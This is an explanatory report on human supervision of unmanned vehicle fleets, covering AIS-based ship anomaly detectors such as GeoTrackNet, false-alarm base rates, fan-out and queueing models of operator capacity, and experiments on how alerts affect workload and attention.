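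Comparing ships with known routes works best where traffic is orderly. TREAD's routes accounted for up to 95% of the position reports in the Strait of Gibraltar, about 70% in the northern Adriatic and only 40% in the Indian Ocean. The designer must either flag every ship that fits no known route or ignore them all, and both choices are poor.

### How GeoTrackNet scores a track

In *GeoTrackNet*, Nguyen, Vadaine and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict a ship's position ten minutes ahead from its past positions, without using routes. The training data were AIS reports from the waters off Ushant, at the western tip of Brittany. The network divides the sea into squares about a kilometre across, speed into one-knot steps and course into five-degree steps, and assigns a probability to each.

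Dividing the sea into squares lets a model predict more than one likely course. Suppose a shipping lane forks, and half the ships go left and half go right. A model that predicts a single average position with some spread around it would rate straight ahead as the most likely course, although no ship takes it. A model that assigns a probability to each square can give high probabilities to both branches and almost none to the gap between them.

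Each report on a new track is scored by the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to what the ship did. A single threshold for the whole map works badly because scores are high in busy lanes and low where the training data contained little traffic. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compared each report with others from the same small area and counted it as abnormal if its score was in the lowest 10%.

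By design, then, about one report in ten is abnormal, and the software has to decide when a run of them is more than chance. It calculates how many equally odd stretches chance alone should produce in a track of that length. For a stretch of $n$ reports with at least $k$ abnormal ones, in a track of $T$ reports,

$$\text{NFA} = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,0.1^{i}\,0.9^{\,n-i}$$

The number of false alarms (NFA) is the number of possible stretches in a track multiplied by the chance that all the reports in a given stretch are abnormal. A four-hour track with 24 reports has 300 possible stretches. The chance that two given reports are both abnormal is 1 in 100, so the NFA for two in a row is 3, which is unremarkable. For six in a row, or an hour of odd behaviour, the chance is 1 in a million and the NFA is 0.0003. A threshold of 0.01 would therefore flag a ship with six abnormal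 reports in a row but not one with two.

The formula treats reports as independent, but a ship that is slow now will probably still be slow in ten minutes. Chance runs are therefore more common than calculated, and an NFA of 0.0003 is not a real false-alarm rate. The GeoTrackNet researchers started with a high threshold and lowered it to remove false positives while keeping the detections they considered true.

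In a test on cargo ships and tankers over about ten days in March 2017, GeoTrackNet flagged 25 tracks, and AIS experts called only one a false alarm. This is encouraging, but the experts were judging whether a track was unusual, which is a much lower standard than whether anyone needed to act. For example, one flagged cargo ship left Brest, turned round and came back. *Detection of Abnormal Vessel Behaviours from AIS data using GeoTrackNet* (Nguyen, Simonin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the ship had been in the shipyard and was most probably on a test trip after repairs, so an operator would not have needed to send a boat to investigate.

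The test also doesn't give a miss rate, because nobody had a complete list of the anomalies in the data. But the experts did find that GeoTrackNet failed to flag ships that crossed the traffic lanes into the separation zone between them, although a simple position check would have caught all of these ships. It is therefore sensible to use a learned detector alongside fixed rules, as Nguyen and colleagues also conclude.

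GeoTrackNet also needs at least four hours of reports before it starts scoring. A ship at 15 knots covers 60 nautical miles in that time, so the method suits surveillance but would be useless for avoiding collisions. The software can also miss anomalies when it keeps too little history. When the researchers split tracks into pieces of at most eight hours, it no longer flagged the ship that returned to Brest, because each leg of the trip looked normal by itself.

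### Newer detectors and their error rates

Recent work has improved the models faster than the evidence about their errors. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Movement Data* (2025) reports that there is no known labelled benchmark for abnormal movement in AIS data, so its researchers compared two versions of a model with each other. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) sets separate thresholds by vessel type and navigational status, which makes sense because circling for an hour is normal for a working fishing boat but may mean that a tanker is in trouble. The anomalies found by one of its smaller models overlapped by 86% with those found by a larger one, but this measures only agreement between the models, which could both make the same mistakes.

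Many researchers now create artificial anomalies. *AIS-LLM* (2025) measures detection on tracks with labelled position shifts and abnormal headings and speeds. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) adds invented ships to real traffic to create abnormal encounters. *A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026) instead proposes an index for rating detectors that work without labels, but an index computed without labels cannot measure how many real problems a detector missed.

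In *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps* (2026), Oliva, Tomei and Setola compared ship voyages with a network of navigable paths across the Baltic Sea. Their measures included how far each ship strayed from the network, how much its speed and course varied, and how close it came to undersea cables. They then distorted tracks to create anomalies and trained a classifier on equal numbers of normal and anomalous voyages. On test data, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.837, meaning it scored a randomly chosen anomalous voyage as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one about 84% of the time.

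An AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so an operator can't tell from it how any particular threshold will perform. If normal and anomalous scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.837 would mean catching about 40% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate. This conversion is rough, and real anomalies may be easier or harder to spot than distorted tracks.

Detecting ships that don't broadcast AIS requires a different method. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) matches radio emissions from ships to AIS tracks, so that an emission with no matching track suggests a "dark" vessel. For ships with a track, the right one was among the top three candidates more than 98% of the time. To test the method on dark vessels, the researchers hid the tracks of a fifth of the 1,022 ships in their sample. Ships that switch off AIS on purpose may also behave differently, which this test can't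 capture.

### Why most alerts can be false even with a good detector

Suppose each vehicle in the invented fleet observes 12 ships an hour, giving the fleet 96 tracks an hour, of which 0.5% are anomalous. The software catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal tracks. This accuracy is a generous assumption, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.99 on the same bell curves.

The fleet then meets 0.48 anomalies an hour and the software flags 0.456 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 95.52 tracks, which is 4.776. The operator gets about 5.2 alerts an hour, of which only about 9% are real. In general, if a share $b$ of tracks is anomalous, and the detection and false-alarm rates are $d$ and $f$, the share of alerts that are real is

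$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f(1-b)}$$

Most of the alerts are false because normal tracks outnumber anomalous ones by 199 to 1. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 95% of the same detector's alerts would be real. High precision on a balanced dataset is therefore very weak evidence of high precision in a working fleet.

Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms increases misses, and vice versa. The table shows the effect over an eight-hour watch with 768 tracks and, on average, 3.8 true anomalies. It again assumes bell curves of equal width.

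| False-alarm rate | Anomalies caught | Alerts per watch | Alerts that are real | Anomalies missed per watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 157 | 2% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 95% | 42 | 9% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 83% | 11 | 29% | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 3 | 74% | 1.6 |

At the loosest setting, the operator gets an alert about every three minutes. If each takes three minutes to check, the operator has no time for anything else. At the strictest setting, most alerts are worth checking, but the software misses three anomalies every two watches.

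The right setting depends on how bad a miss is. Tightening the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% spares the operator about 31 false alarms per watch and adds 0.45 misses, so it is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 70 times as bad as a false alarm. Tightening it again to 0.1% is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about seven times as bad. For a patrol looking for illegal fishing, that could be reasonable. For one looking for people in the water, it would not be. (This counts only the operator's time, and people who hear many false alarms may also start to respond more slowly or ignore them.)

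A second check can do better than any threshold. Suppose a camera examines each ship that the track detector flags, and confirms 90% of the real anomalies and 5% of the false alarms. The operator would then get about five alerts per watch instead of 42, and 63% of them would be real. Together, the two checks would still catch about 86% of anomalies. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true in fog or a storm.

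### Floods and silence

Alerts that average 5.2 an hour can still arrive in bursts. If alerts were independent, an hour with 12 or more would come about once in 140 hours. But a failed radio relay could cut off four boats at once, and each boat could then raise three alerts, for the lost link, an out-of-date position and a missed deadline. That single fault could produce 12 alerts in perhaps a minute.

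Weather can also trigger flags. On the night of 25 March 2017, a headwind of about 30 knots slowed ships entering the English Channel, and GeoTrackNet flagged several of them. The model had no weather data, and its training data included few such nights. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking flagged tracks against wind and currents.

The same problem develops more slowly as the seasons change. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on winter traffic and tested it on September traffic, the average score for cargo ships and tankers barely changed, from −5.83 to −5.93. For all vessels, it fell from −6.53 to −7.43, largely because fishing patterns had changed. With a threshold set in March, the software would start flagging ordinary fishing by autumn unless someone retrained the model.

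Some detectors flag a large share of ships even on an ordinary day. *Federated Learning and Trajectory Compression for Enhanced AIS Coverage* (2025) applied one to a day of Danish AIS data. It marked only 3.5% of the reports as anomalous (5,920 of 168,829), but those came from 72 of the 94 vessels. Most of the flagged reports occurred in sequences, so software could combine each sequence into one event. In the invented fleet, it could also combine the 12 radio alerts into one. But if boat 2's engine overheated during the same minute, its alert could be lost in the group.

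A sensor failure that triggers no alert is more dangerous than one that does, because nothing appears to be wrong. If a temperature sensor sticks at 70°C, its reading will never cross a limit. If an AIS receiver fails, the software has no tracks to score, and the operator's screen may look the same as on a quiet night. Designers can partly solve this by having the software raise a separate fault alert when data is missing or suspiciously constant. They can also feed the software an occasional artificial anomaly to check that it still responds.

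A learned detector can also miss anomalies in unfamiliar places. GeoTrackNet compares each report with others from the same area, so a strange track hardly stands out where the model predicts ordinary traffic badly. Nguyen and colleagues found that it failed to detect rare events in areas with little traffic. The method also assumes that most behaviour in its training data is normal. If smugglers used the same route every week during the training period, the model could learn to classify that route as normal.

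Finally, ships can deliberately avoid detection. CSIS found that many of its suspect vessels turned off their AIS, changed names or masked their movements. An unmanned boat's radar or camera may still pick up a ship that isn't transmitting AIS, but many small craft don't have to carry it, so flagging every vessel without it would bring back the base-rate problem.

### What Task Force 59 has published

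The US Navy set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain in September 2021 to bring unmanned vehicles and AI into its Middle East operations, including the detection of unusual vessel behaviour. In Military Times' *Navy boosting USV presence network capability in Middle East* (2022), Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said that about 8,000 ships were under way in the Arabian Gulf and that no human could pick out the movements that departed from the "pattern of life". He said that AI could, and that it was "pretty accurate".

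*Maritime Domain Awareness Starts with Seeing What's on the Sea* (Lundquist, 2022) describes a three-week exercise called Digital Horizon, in which unmanned boats and aircraft sent data to a control centre ashore. Software there separated normal from abnormal activity so that people could investigate the abnormal contacts. The exercise applied supervision by exception to the surrounding traffic as well as to the vehicles.

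The Navy has published figures on how much it uses its unmanned systems, but not on how accurately their software flags things. U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Task Force 59 Completes Digital Horizon Event* (2022) reports 15 systems, 17 industry partners and more than 25,000 hours of unmanned boat operation over the previous year. DefenseScoop's *Navy's Task Force 59 reaches full operational capability* (2023) gives a total of over 30,000 hours. Neither these two sources nor the two 2022 news reports give a false-alarm rate, a miss rate or the number of alerts.

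The task force has since moved into combat. Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026) reports that one of its unmanned Corsair boats helped recover two US service members after a helicopter went down near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, and that three Corsairs struck an Iranian naval base a month later. These missions show that the boats can be useful in war, but not how well the software picks out unusual ships.

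Cooper's remark is consistent with very different false-alarm rates. If software scored each of the 8,000 ships once a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 80 false alarms a day and a 5% rate about 400. Someone could fairly call either detector "pretty accurate", but the second would need five times as many people to check its false alarms.

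## How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Researchers usually answer this question with fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle at an acceptable level of performance. The simplest formula, which needs only two measurements, tends to overestimate fan-out because it leaves out the time vehicles spend waiting for the operator.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without the operator's attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich picture it as a curve of the robot's effectiveness, which falls gradually after the operator turns away. Neglect time ends when effectiveness drops below a chosen minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring the vehicle back to acceptable performance.

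Suppose a patrol boat can run for 300 seconds by itself and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. It takes up 30 seconds in every 330, or one eleventh of the operator's attention, so the operator has enough attention for 11 such boats. In general, with neglect time NT and interaction time IT,

$$\text{FO} = \frac{\text{NT} + \text{IT}}{\text{IT}} = \frac{\text{NT}}{\text{IT}} + 1$$

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, reach the same formula by counting how many other vehicles the operator can attend to while one runs by itself. If the operator can fit in ten 30-second interactions, each with a different boat, the total is 11 boats, including the first.

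The answer depends on the chosen minimum. If a boat has to stay within 20 metres of its route instead of 50, it needs attention sooner, and fan-out falls even though neither the boat nor the operator has changed. A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the job may also take longer.

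Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the formula on people directing simulated robots through mazes in search of ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, which was more than the researchers expected anyone to use, and fan-out was the average number in motion. Robots that stopped at every obstacle gave a fan-out of about 1.5, and robots that planned a path around nearby obstacles gave 5.1. The path-planning robots reached 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles but only 4.0 in the original mazes when a lower-resolution screen forced people to scroll. (Motivation mattered as well. Some early participants took their payment without really trying, and fan-out rose after Olsen and Wood turned the trials into races with cash prizes.)

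Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator, by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. These times were consistently too long, because people redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end and set it shorter goals than it could manage because they didn't trust it. Tests without an operator will therefore probably overstate how long operators leave a vehicle alone.

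### Adding the time vehicles spend waiting

The basic formula works only if each vehicle needs help just as the operator finishes with another. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added wait time, WT:

$$\text{FO} = \frac{\text{NT}}{\text{IT} + \text{WT}} + 1$$

If each boat in the example also waits 30 seconds for the operator, fan-out drops from 11 to 300/60 + 1, or 6.

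Cummings and Mitchell identify three causes of waiting. The first is the interaction itself. When an operator turns to boat 4 after several minutes on boat 2, boat 4 waits while the operator remembers what it was doing, works out what is wrong and gives a command. The formula counts this time as part of IT. WT covers the other two causes. Boat 4 may wait because the operator is still busy with boat 2, or because the operator is free but hasn't noticed that boat 4 needs help.

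The formula counts each second a vehicle waits as a second of the operator's time. This makes sense when the operator is idle because nothing seems to be wrong. But when vehicles queue, the operator is working on another vehicle, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. Counting it twice makes the estimate of how many vehicles one person can supervise too low. Waits also get longer as a fleet grows, so using waits measured with four vehicles to estimate for ten makes the result too high. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, but because the errors run in both directions, it is safer to treat it as a rough correction.

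Twelve people took part in the test. Most had military or piloting experience, but none had operated unmanned aircraft in service. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, while the participants rerouted them around new threats, kept them on schedule for their targets and answered questions from a simulated commander. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13.

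The participants worked in four groups of three, each with a different kind of decision support. One group had the schedule as a table of text and another had it as a timeline. A third group's timeline also predicted busy periods and suggested changes. For the last group, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, an arrangement called management by exception.

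Most of the waiting occurred because operators had not noticed that a vehicle needed attention. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 for interaction and 35 for queues. Including all the waits cut the predicted capacity in the busier session by between 36% and 67%, depending on the decision support. The fall was 36% under management by exception, so automating the firing did not remove the problem. The group with suggested schedule changes struggled most in that session because of the fixation on future schedules mentioned earlier. The basic formula did not show this, but the revised one indicated that four aircraft were too many for them.

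With three people per group, the exact percentages don't mean much. The measure of not noticing is also quite crude. Cummings and Mitchell counted a participant as not noticing whenever an aircraft needed attention and, according to the computer's record of their actions, the participant was not working on anything. That would include someone who had seen the problem and was thinking about it before clicking.

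Still, the result is encouraging for supervision by exception, because alerts are meant to reduce this kind of waiting. Common lapses included leaving an aircraft circling after forgetting to fire and letting one fly into a threat area. Software could easily detect both. About 88% of the waiting outside interactions occurred because operators didn't notice that a vehicle needed attention. If the same share applied to the 30-second wait in the boat example, and alerts eliminated that share entirely, fan-out would rise from 6 to almost 10. That is a best case, since an alert can't help with a problem the software misses.

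### Why queues grow so quickly

An alert tells the operator that a boat needs help, but it doesn't give the operator any more time. Suppose each of the eight vehicles in the invented fleet raises two alerts an hour, at random, and each alert takes two minutes to handle on average. The operator then has 32 minutes of work an hour. With 28 minutes to spare, it might seem that alerts would hardly ever have to wait, but random alerts sometimes arrive close together. For a simple queue of this kind, the mean wait before the operator starts on an alert is

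$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\, s$$

where $s$ is the mean handling time and $\rho$ is the share of the time that the operator is busy. With eight vehicles, $\rho$ is 32/60 and the mean wait is about 2.3 minutes.

| Vehicles | Share of time operator is busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53% | 2.3 minutes |
| 10 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 13 | 87% | 13 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 28 minutes |
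| 15 | 100% | grows without limit |

Going from 8 vehicles to 14 increases the work by 75% but makes the mean wait 12 times as long. With 30 minutes of neglect time and two minutes of interaction time, the basic fan-out formula gives a limit of 16 vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Capping busy time at 70% would limit the operator here to ten vehicles.

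The mean also doesn't show how long some alerts wait. Even with eight vehicles, about one alert in four waits more than three minutes, which would be too long for boat 3 and the fishing vessel in the earlier example. The software could avoid this by sorting alerts by deadline, but less urgent alerts would then wait longer.

These figures apply if alerts arrive independently, the operator handles them one at a time in order of arrival, and handling times vary a lot, with many short and a few long. If every alert took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long.

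The calculation also assumes that a vehicle keeps raising new alerts while an earlier one waits. If it raises none until the operator has dealt with the earlier alert, the mean wait is only about 1.3 minutes with 8 vehicles and 3.9 minutes with 14. The better assumption depends on the type of alert. A boat that has stopped with an overheated engine probably won't report another engine fault, but ships will keep passing it, and its software may flag several before the operator has looked at the first.

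Alerts are not independent in a storm. Suppose a squall makes all eight vehicles raise an alert in the same minute. If each takes two minutes to handle, these alerts wait seven minutes on average, and the last one waits 14. Ordinary alerts keep arriving, so clearing the queue takes about 34 minutes on average. The squall adds only eight alerts to the 128 expected in an eight-hour watch, so this backlog would be hard to predict from the average alert rate. If the storm also doubled the alert rate, the operator would have 64 minutes of work an hour, and the backlog would grow until the weather improved.

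Cummings and Mitchell saw similar bunching without a storm. In the busier session, the group that received suggested schedule changes built up most of its queueing time in a few large queues near the end, when several difficult replans coincided.

False alarms also take up time. Suppose 5.2 of the fleet's 16 alerts an hour come from the ship detector in the earlier example, set to a 5% false-alarm rate. Loosening the detector to a 20% rate, so that it misses fewer unusual ships, would raise the total to just over 30 an hour. That is more than the operator can handle, so an overheating engine could go unattended.

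### Mixed fleets and discrete-event models

Fan-out assumes identical vehicles. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues suggested checking whether each vehicle's neglect time, the time it can run without attention, is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose one operator supervises five boats and three aircraft. Each boat can run alone for 600 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention, while each aircraft can run alone for 200 seconds and then needs 30. While one aircraft runs alone, the operator would have to deal with the five boats and the other two aircraft, which takes 360 seconds. The team fails the test because this is longer than the aircraft's 200-second neglect time.

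The operator could still manage this fleet by attending to the aircraft more often than the boats. One round could be all three aircraft, two boats, the aircraft again, two more boats, the aircraft again and the last boat. This takes 570 seconds and leaves no aircraft unattended for more than 180 seconds and no boat for more than 510. Whether one person can manage a mixed fleet can therefore depend on the order in which they attend to the vehicles, and a formula that ignores order can't account for this.

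A discrete-event model can simulate one operator supervising several vehicles. The computer keeps a list of coming events, such as boat 2 needing help at 10:04 and the operator finishing with an aircraft at 10:05. It jumps from one event to the next, updating which vehicles are waiting. Researchers can run the model many times with random variations, change the order in which the operator helps vehicles, and add details such as the time lost switching between them.

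In *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme and Cummings (2007) simulated one operator supervising three vehicles, with no human participants. In the baseline team, each vehicle was an aircraft that could run unattended for about 60 seconds (its neglect time) and needed about 10 seconds of the operator's attention (its interaction time). Replacing one aircraft with a surface vessel that could run unattended for only 30 seconds made performance worse. Replacing one with a radio-relay aircraft that could run unattended for 120 seconds left the operator less busy. This second change improved performance if the simulated operator habitually checked vehicles before they needed it, but otherwise made no significant difference to performance.

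A team with neglect times of 30, 60 and 120 seconds also did worse than the baseline. Nehme and Cummings treated the two teams as having the same average neglect time and attributed the difference to switching between unlike vehicles and tasks. But the mixed team's average was 70 seconds, and even that figure is misleading because workload depends on how often the vehicles need help. Ignoring interaction time, the mixed team needed attention 3.5 times a minute and the baseline team three times, so the mixed team would have kept the operator busier even if switching took no time.

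Nehme and Cummings also assumed that the operator in their model would notice a vehicle fastest when busy half the time, and more slowly when busier or less busy. This is plausible, but they did not fit the curve to observations.

In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme built a model from the observed behaviour of 64 people supervising teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles. Each team had eight minutes to carry objects out of a building before it blew up, destroying any vehicles still inside. As the team grew from two vehicles to six, participants collected more objects but also lost more vehicles. Teams of eight did not collect significantly more objects than teams of six.

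Sixteen of the participants had no decision aids. The researchers used their logs to record how vehicles behaved with and without attention, how long people took to choose the next vehicle, and which one they chose. The model simulated the mission 5,000 times for each team size by sampling randomly from these records. To predict the effect of a new aid, the researchers edited the records and ran the model again. For example, one aid helped people find a city on a map, a task that stood in for identifying an object in camera images. In a separate test, the aid saved about five seconds per search, so the researchers shortened those searches in the records.

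Most of the predictions fell within the margin of error around the other groups' results, but this is a fairly lenient test because with 16 people per group the margins were wide. The model's clearest failure was with management by exception, in which vehicles chose new destinations themselves unless the operator overruled them within 15 seconds. It predicted fewer losses in two-vehicle teams than occurred. Crandall and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the vehicles too much, though they had no direct evidence of this. The model could not have predicted such a change, because its simulated operator behaved like people who had worked without the automation. Models like this are more reliable for changes that speed up a step than for changes that lead people to watch less carefully.

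### Why there is no single ratio

*Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, gives a range from crews of two or three people for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots. It also cites a paper in which Hancock and colleagues ask whether the ratio is the right question. This is a good objection because the ratio depends on much more than the operator's abilities.

The number of vehicles one person can supervise depends partly on the vehicles' autonomy. If better software halved each vehicle's alert rate in the queue example, one person could supervise 16 vehicles with the same mean wait as for eight now.

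The ratio also depends on how closely the vehicles' tasks are linked. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a Navy laboratory's simulation in which one operator defends an oil platform with aircraft, surface boats and underwater vehicles. Only the boats can identify unknown vessels, and only the underwater vehicles can attack hostile ones. An underwater vehicle that needs no help may therefore sit idle while a boat waits for the operator. Fan-out can't represent this, so the laboratory modeled the work as a network of queues, in which tasks can move from one queue to another. Links between vehicles can also save work, since a play that sends four boats to search a channel may need only one command.

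The acceptable level of risk can change the answer just as much. Under the table's assumptions, one person can supervise 12 vehicles if a mean wait of eight minutes is acceptable. The limit falls to four if 95% of alerts must get attention within five minutes. Twelve might be reasonable for boats surveying empty seabed, but even four could be too many for boats working among ferries.

Supervising fewer vehicles than the maximum can also improve total performance. At full fan-out, each vehicle gets attention only when its performance has fallen to the minimum, but an operator with spare time can step in earlier. In a simulation by Whetten and colleagues, total performance peaked when the operator used only about half of the available capacity, though the exact share depends on the model's assumptions.

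These models can still rule out some fleets. In the queue example, each vehicle needs four minutes of the operator's time an hour, so no screen layout will let one person keep up with 15 vehicles unless it reduces that time. The models can also be used to compare improvements, and here they give a strong reason to work on faster diagnosis. Halving either the handling time or the alert rate would allow 16 vehicles, but the mean wait would be 1.1 minutes with the shorter handling time and 2.3 minutes with the lower alert rate, because shorter handling clears each alert ahead in the queue twice as fast.

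## Does supervision by exception reduce workload, and what does it do to attention?

Alerts help operators notice faults sooner, but experiments have not shown that they make the work less demanding. Operators tend to use the attention this frees for other parts of the job, and an alert about one vehicle can draw them away from a problem on another. Few experiments compare alerting with continuous monitoring. In most, every participant had alerts, and the researchers varied how the software ranked the alerts or how far it could act without approval.

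### Robot teams with and without alerts

The most direct comparison comes from a simulated search for victims in an office building. *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011) first reported it, and *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues) gives fuller figures. Thirty people each supervised six ground robots that followed set routes through rooms full of furniture. Their main task was to spot victims in small camera pictures and mark them on a map. When a robot got stuck, they had to find it and drive it by hand to its next waypoint. None had controlled robots before, and they trained for 15 minutes.

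Each person completed three 15-minute sessions. One session had no alerts, so the operator had to notice from the map or camera pictures that a robot had stopped. In another, a status panel showed all six robots and turned a robot's tile yellow when that robot had a problem. In the third, the panel showed only the oldest alert and hid the rest until the operator had dealt with it.

| | No alerts | All alerts shown | Oldest alert only |
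|---|---|---|---|
| Total time before the operator turned to failed robots | 1,210 s | 933 s | 1,120 s |
| Total time before the operator turned to robots with a victim in view | 1,559 s | 1,303 s | 1,548 s |
| Average time from selecting a robot to marking its victim | 14.9 s | 17.6 s | 16.0 s |

Showing all the alerts cut the total time that failed robots spent waiting by 277 seconds, or 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50 to 500 seconds implied by the published figures. This is a small to moderate effect, equal to 0.46 standard deviations of the difference between a person's two sessions. Six robots have a combined 5,400 seconds in a 15-minute session, so the share of robot time lost to waiting fell from about 22% to 17%.

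This is an improvement, but most of the wait remained. In the earlier example, where each boat waited 30 seconds for the operator, a 23% cut would raise fan-out from 6 to about 6.6, compared with almost 10 in the best case. Some of the remaining delay was probably deliberate, because an operator who saw a tile turn yellow might sensibly finish marking a victim first. The alerts may also have been easy to overlook, since they were coloured tiles at the edge of a busy screen. The Navy's boat operators missed too many alarms until the designers added spoken messages.

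Operators with all the alerts also turned to robots with a victim in view 16% sooner, although no alert pointed to a victim. This is the best evidence that alerts free attention for other work. People who no longer had to check whether each robot was moving could look at the camera pictures instead.

Even so, they did not find more victims or search a larger area, and their NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ significantly from those in the session without alerts. Thirty people may be too few to reveal a modest difference in workload. But there is also good reason to expect little change, because operators always had more area to search. An operator who saved a minute on faults could spend it looking for victims, and would finish the session about as tired. Alerts might reduce workload more on a patrol where little happens, but the operator would then have trouble staying attentive.

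The last row of the table suggests a drawback. With all the alerts on display, operators took 2.7 seconds longer to mark a victim after selecting the robot. Lewis and colleagues treat this time as a measure of situation awareness, because operators had to work out where the robot was and which way its camera pointed. Operators who have been watching the map all along may get their bearings faster than those coming from a fault elsewhere. However, *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, a companion paper by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, has a summary table that lists the same difference in the opposite direction. The overall test across the three conditions was also not significant, so the drawback is uncertain.

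The robots in this experiment worked independently, which makes alerting easier. A robot can detect that it is stuck without information about the others. Chien and colleagues point out that an abnormal state is much harder to define for a whole team. In a coordinated search, each boat might be working properly while the boats together leave the middle of the area unsearched. The result therefore applies better to five boats patrolling separate areas than to five boats sharing one search.

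### Letting operators choose which alert to handle

If alerts improve performance by directing attention, software that directs it more precisely might improve performance further. Lewis and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which 30 people each supervised eight robots. The robots had four kinds of fault, including frozen cameras and disappearing from the map, and some took longer to fix than others. Every condition had alerts, so the experiment compares ways of presenting them and can't show whether having alerts is better than unaided monitoring.

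One group of operators saw all the alerts together, another saw only the oldest, and a third saw only the one with the quickest repair. Operators who saw all the alerts and chose for themselves resolved about as many faults as those shown the quickest repair, and both groups resolved more than those who had to take the oldest first. In queueing theory, handling the shortest job first completes the most jobs in a given time, so the group shown the quickest repair should have resolved the most faults unless the operators who chose for themselves were already picking the quickest repairs first.

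Lewis and colleagues suggest that people switch between tasks more efficiently when they choose to switch. They also considered a simpler explanation, that a forced queue sends operators to distant robots whose surroundings they don't recognise. The data did not support this, because in the first experiment the average distance between one selected robot and the next was almost the same whether operators or the software chose the alert. The first explanation remains plausible, but neither experiment tested it directly.

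Operators who saw all the alerts and could choose among them failed to mark 15 victims who had appeared on camera, compared with 13 for those shown the quickest repair first and 11 for those shown the oldest alert first. The operators who could choose also reported more frustration, although their overall workload was no higher. The list of unresolved faults may have drawn their attention away from the pictures, or their robots, which travelled slightly farther on average, may have passed more victims. Operators found about the same number of victims in all three conditions, which fits either explanation.

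The Navy's simulator tests give some support to the first explanation, because alarms drew sailors' attention away from vessels that appeared only on video. In both cases the software covered one kind of problem and left the operator to find another by looking. For the fleet of five boats and three aircraft, a design that ranks alerts but lets the operator override the order seems sensible. It would still need to limit how long fault alerts can keep the operator away from the cameras.

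### Alerts about the health and position of aircraft

Porat and colleagues provide the closest equivalent for aircraft. Five experienced military operators first compared health readings with a paper checklist, which took five minutes per aircraft. When software marked the faults, the check took two minutes. Over several further rounds, each with more aircraft, the researchers grouped the readings into four categories, then replaced these with a single icon for each aircraft on the map.

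The round that introduced the map icons also added an alert for aircraft that had strayed from their routes. The time operators took to notice a stray aircraft fell from about three minutes to about five seconds. The same people took part in every round, but practice is an unlikely explanation because the time had not improved in any earlier round. Moving the icons onto the map may have helped a little, but an improvement this large almost certainly came mainly from the alert, even with only five participants and no reported significance test. An aircraft at 100 knots would cover about nine kilometres in three minutes and about 260 metres in five seconds.

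With this display, operators could keep up with 15 to 17 aircraft. Porat and colleagues concluded that one experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15, but this figure covers only monitoring the aircraft's health and position. In the final round, the researchers added graphs showing how each reading had changed over time. Operators then found the source of a fault in under five minutes in 95% of cases, whereas before it had taken them 13 minutes on average. But they managed only about ten aircraft, because they spent more of their time on diagnosis. They had been able to supervise 15 earlier partly because they left much of the diagnosis undone.

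Camera work reduced the number much further. In a separate study, ten operators with similar experience each used three aircraft to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. The aircraft largely flew themselves, and the software could stay locked on to a moving target the operator chose, but operators had to find the events on video. Only three completed the four-minute scenarios with any success, and the other seven gave up. An alert about an overheating engine would not have helped them, because they struggled to follow three video feeds at once.

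Lim, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, tested whether better ranking helps with a visual task. Thirty volunteers supervised six simulated aircraft. Each time an aircraft crossed a mission zone, they had to decide whether a target was present. Both versions of the display alerted them to each crossing with a coloured panel. The new version also turned an aircraft's time bar red in its last five seconds over the zone and suggested which aircraft to attend to next, based on the deadlines and a record of where the operator was looking.

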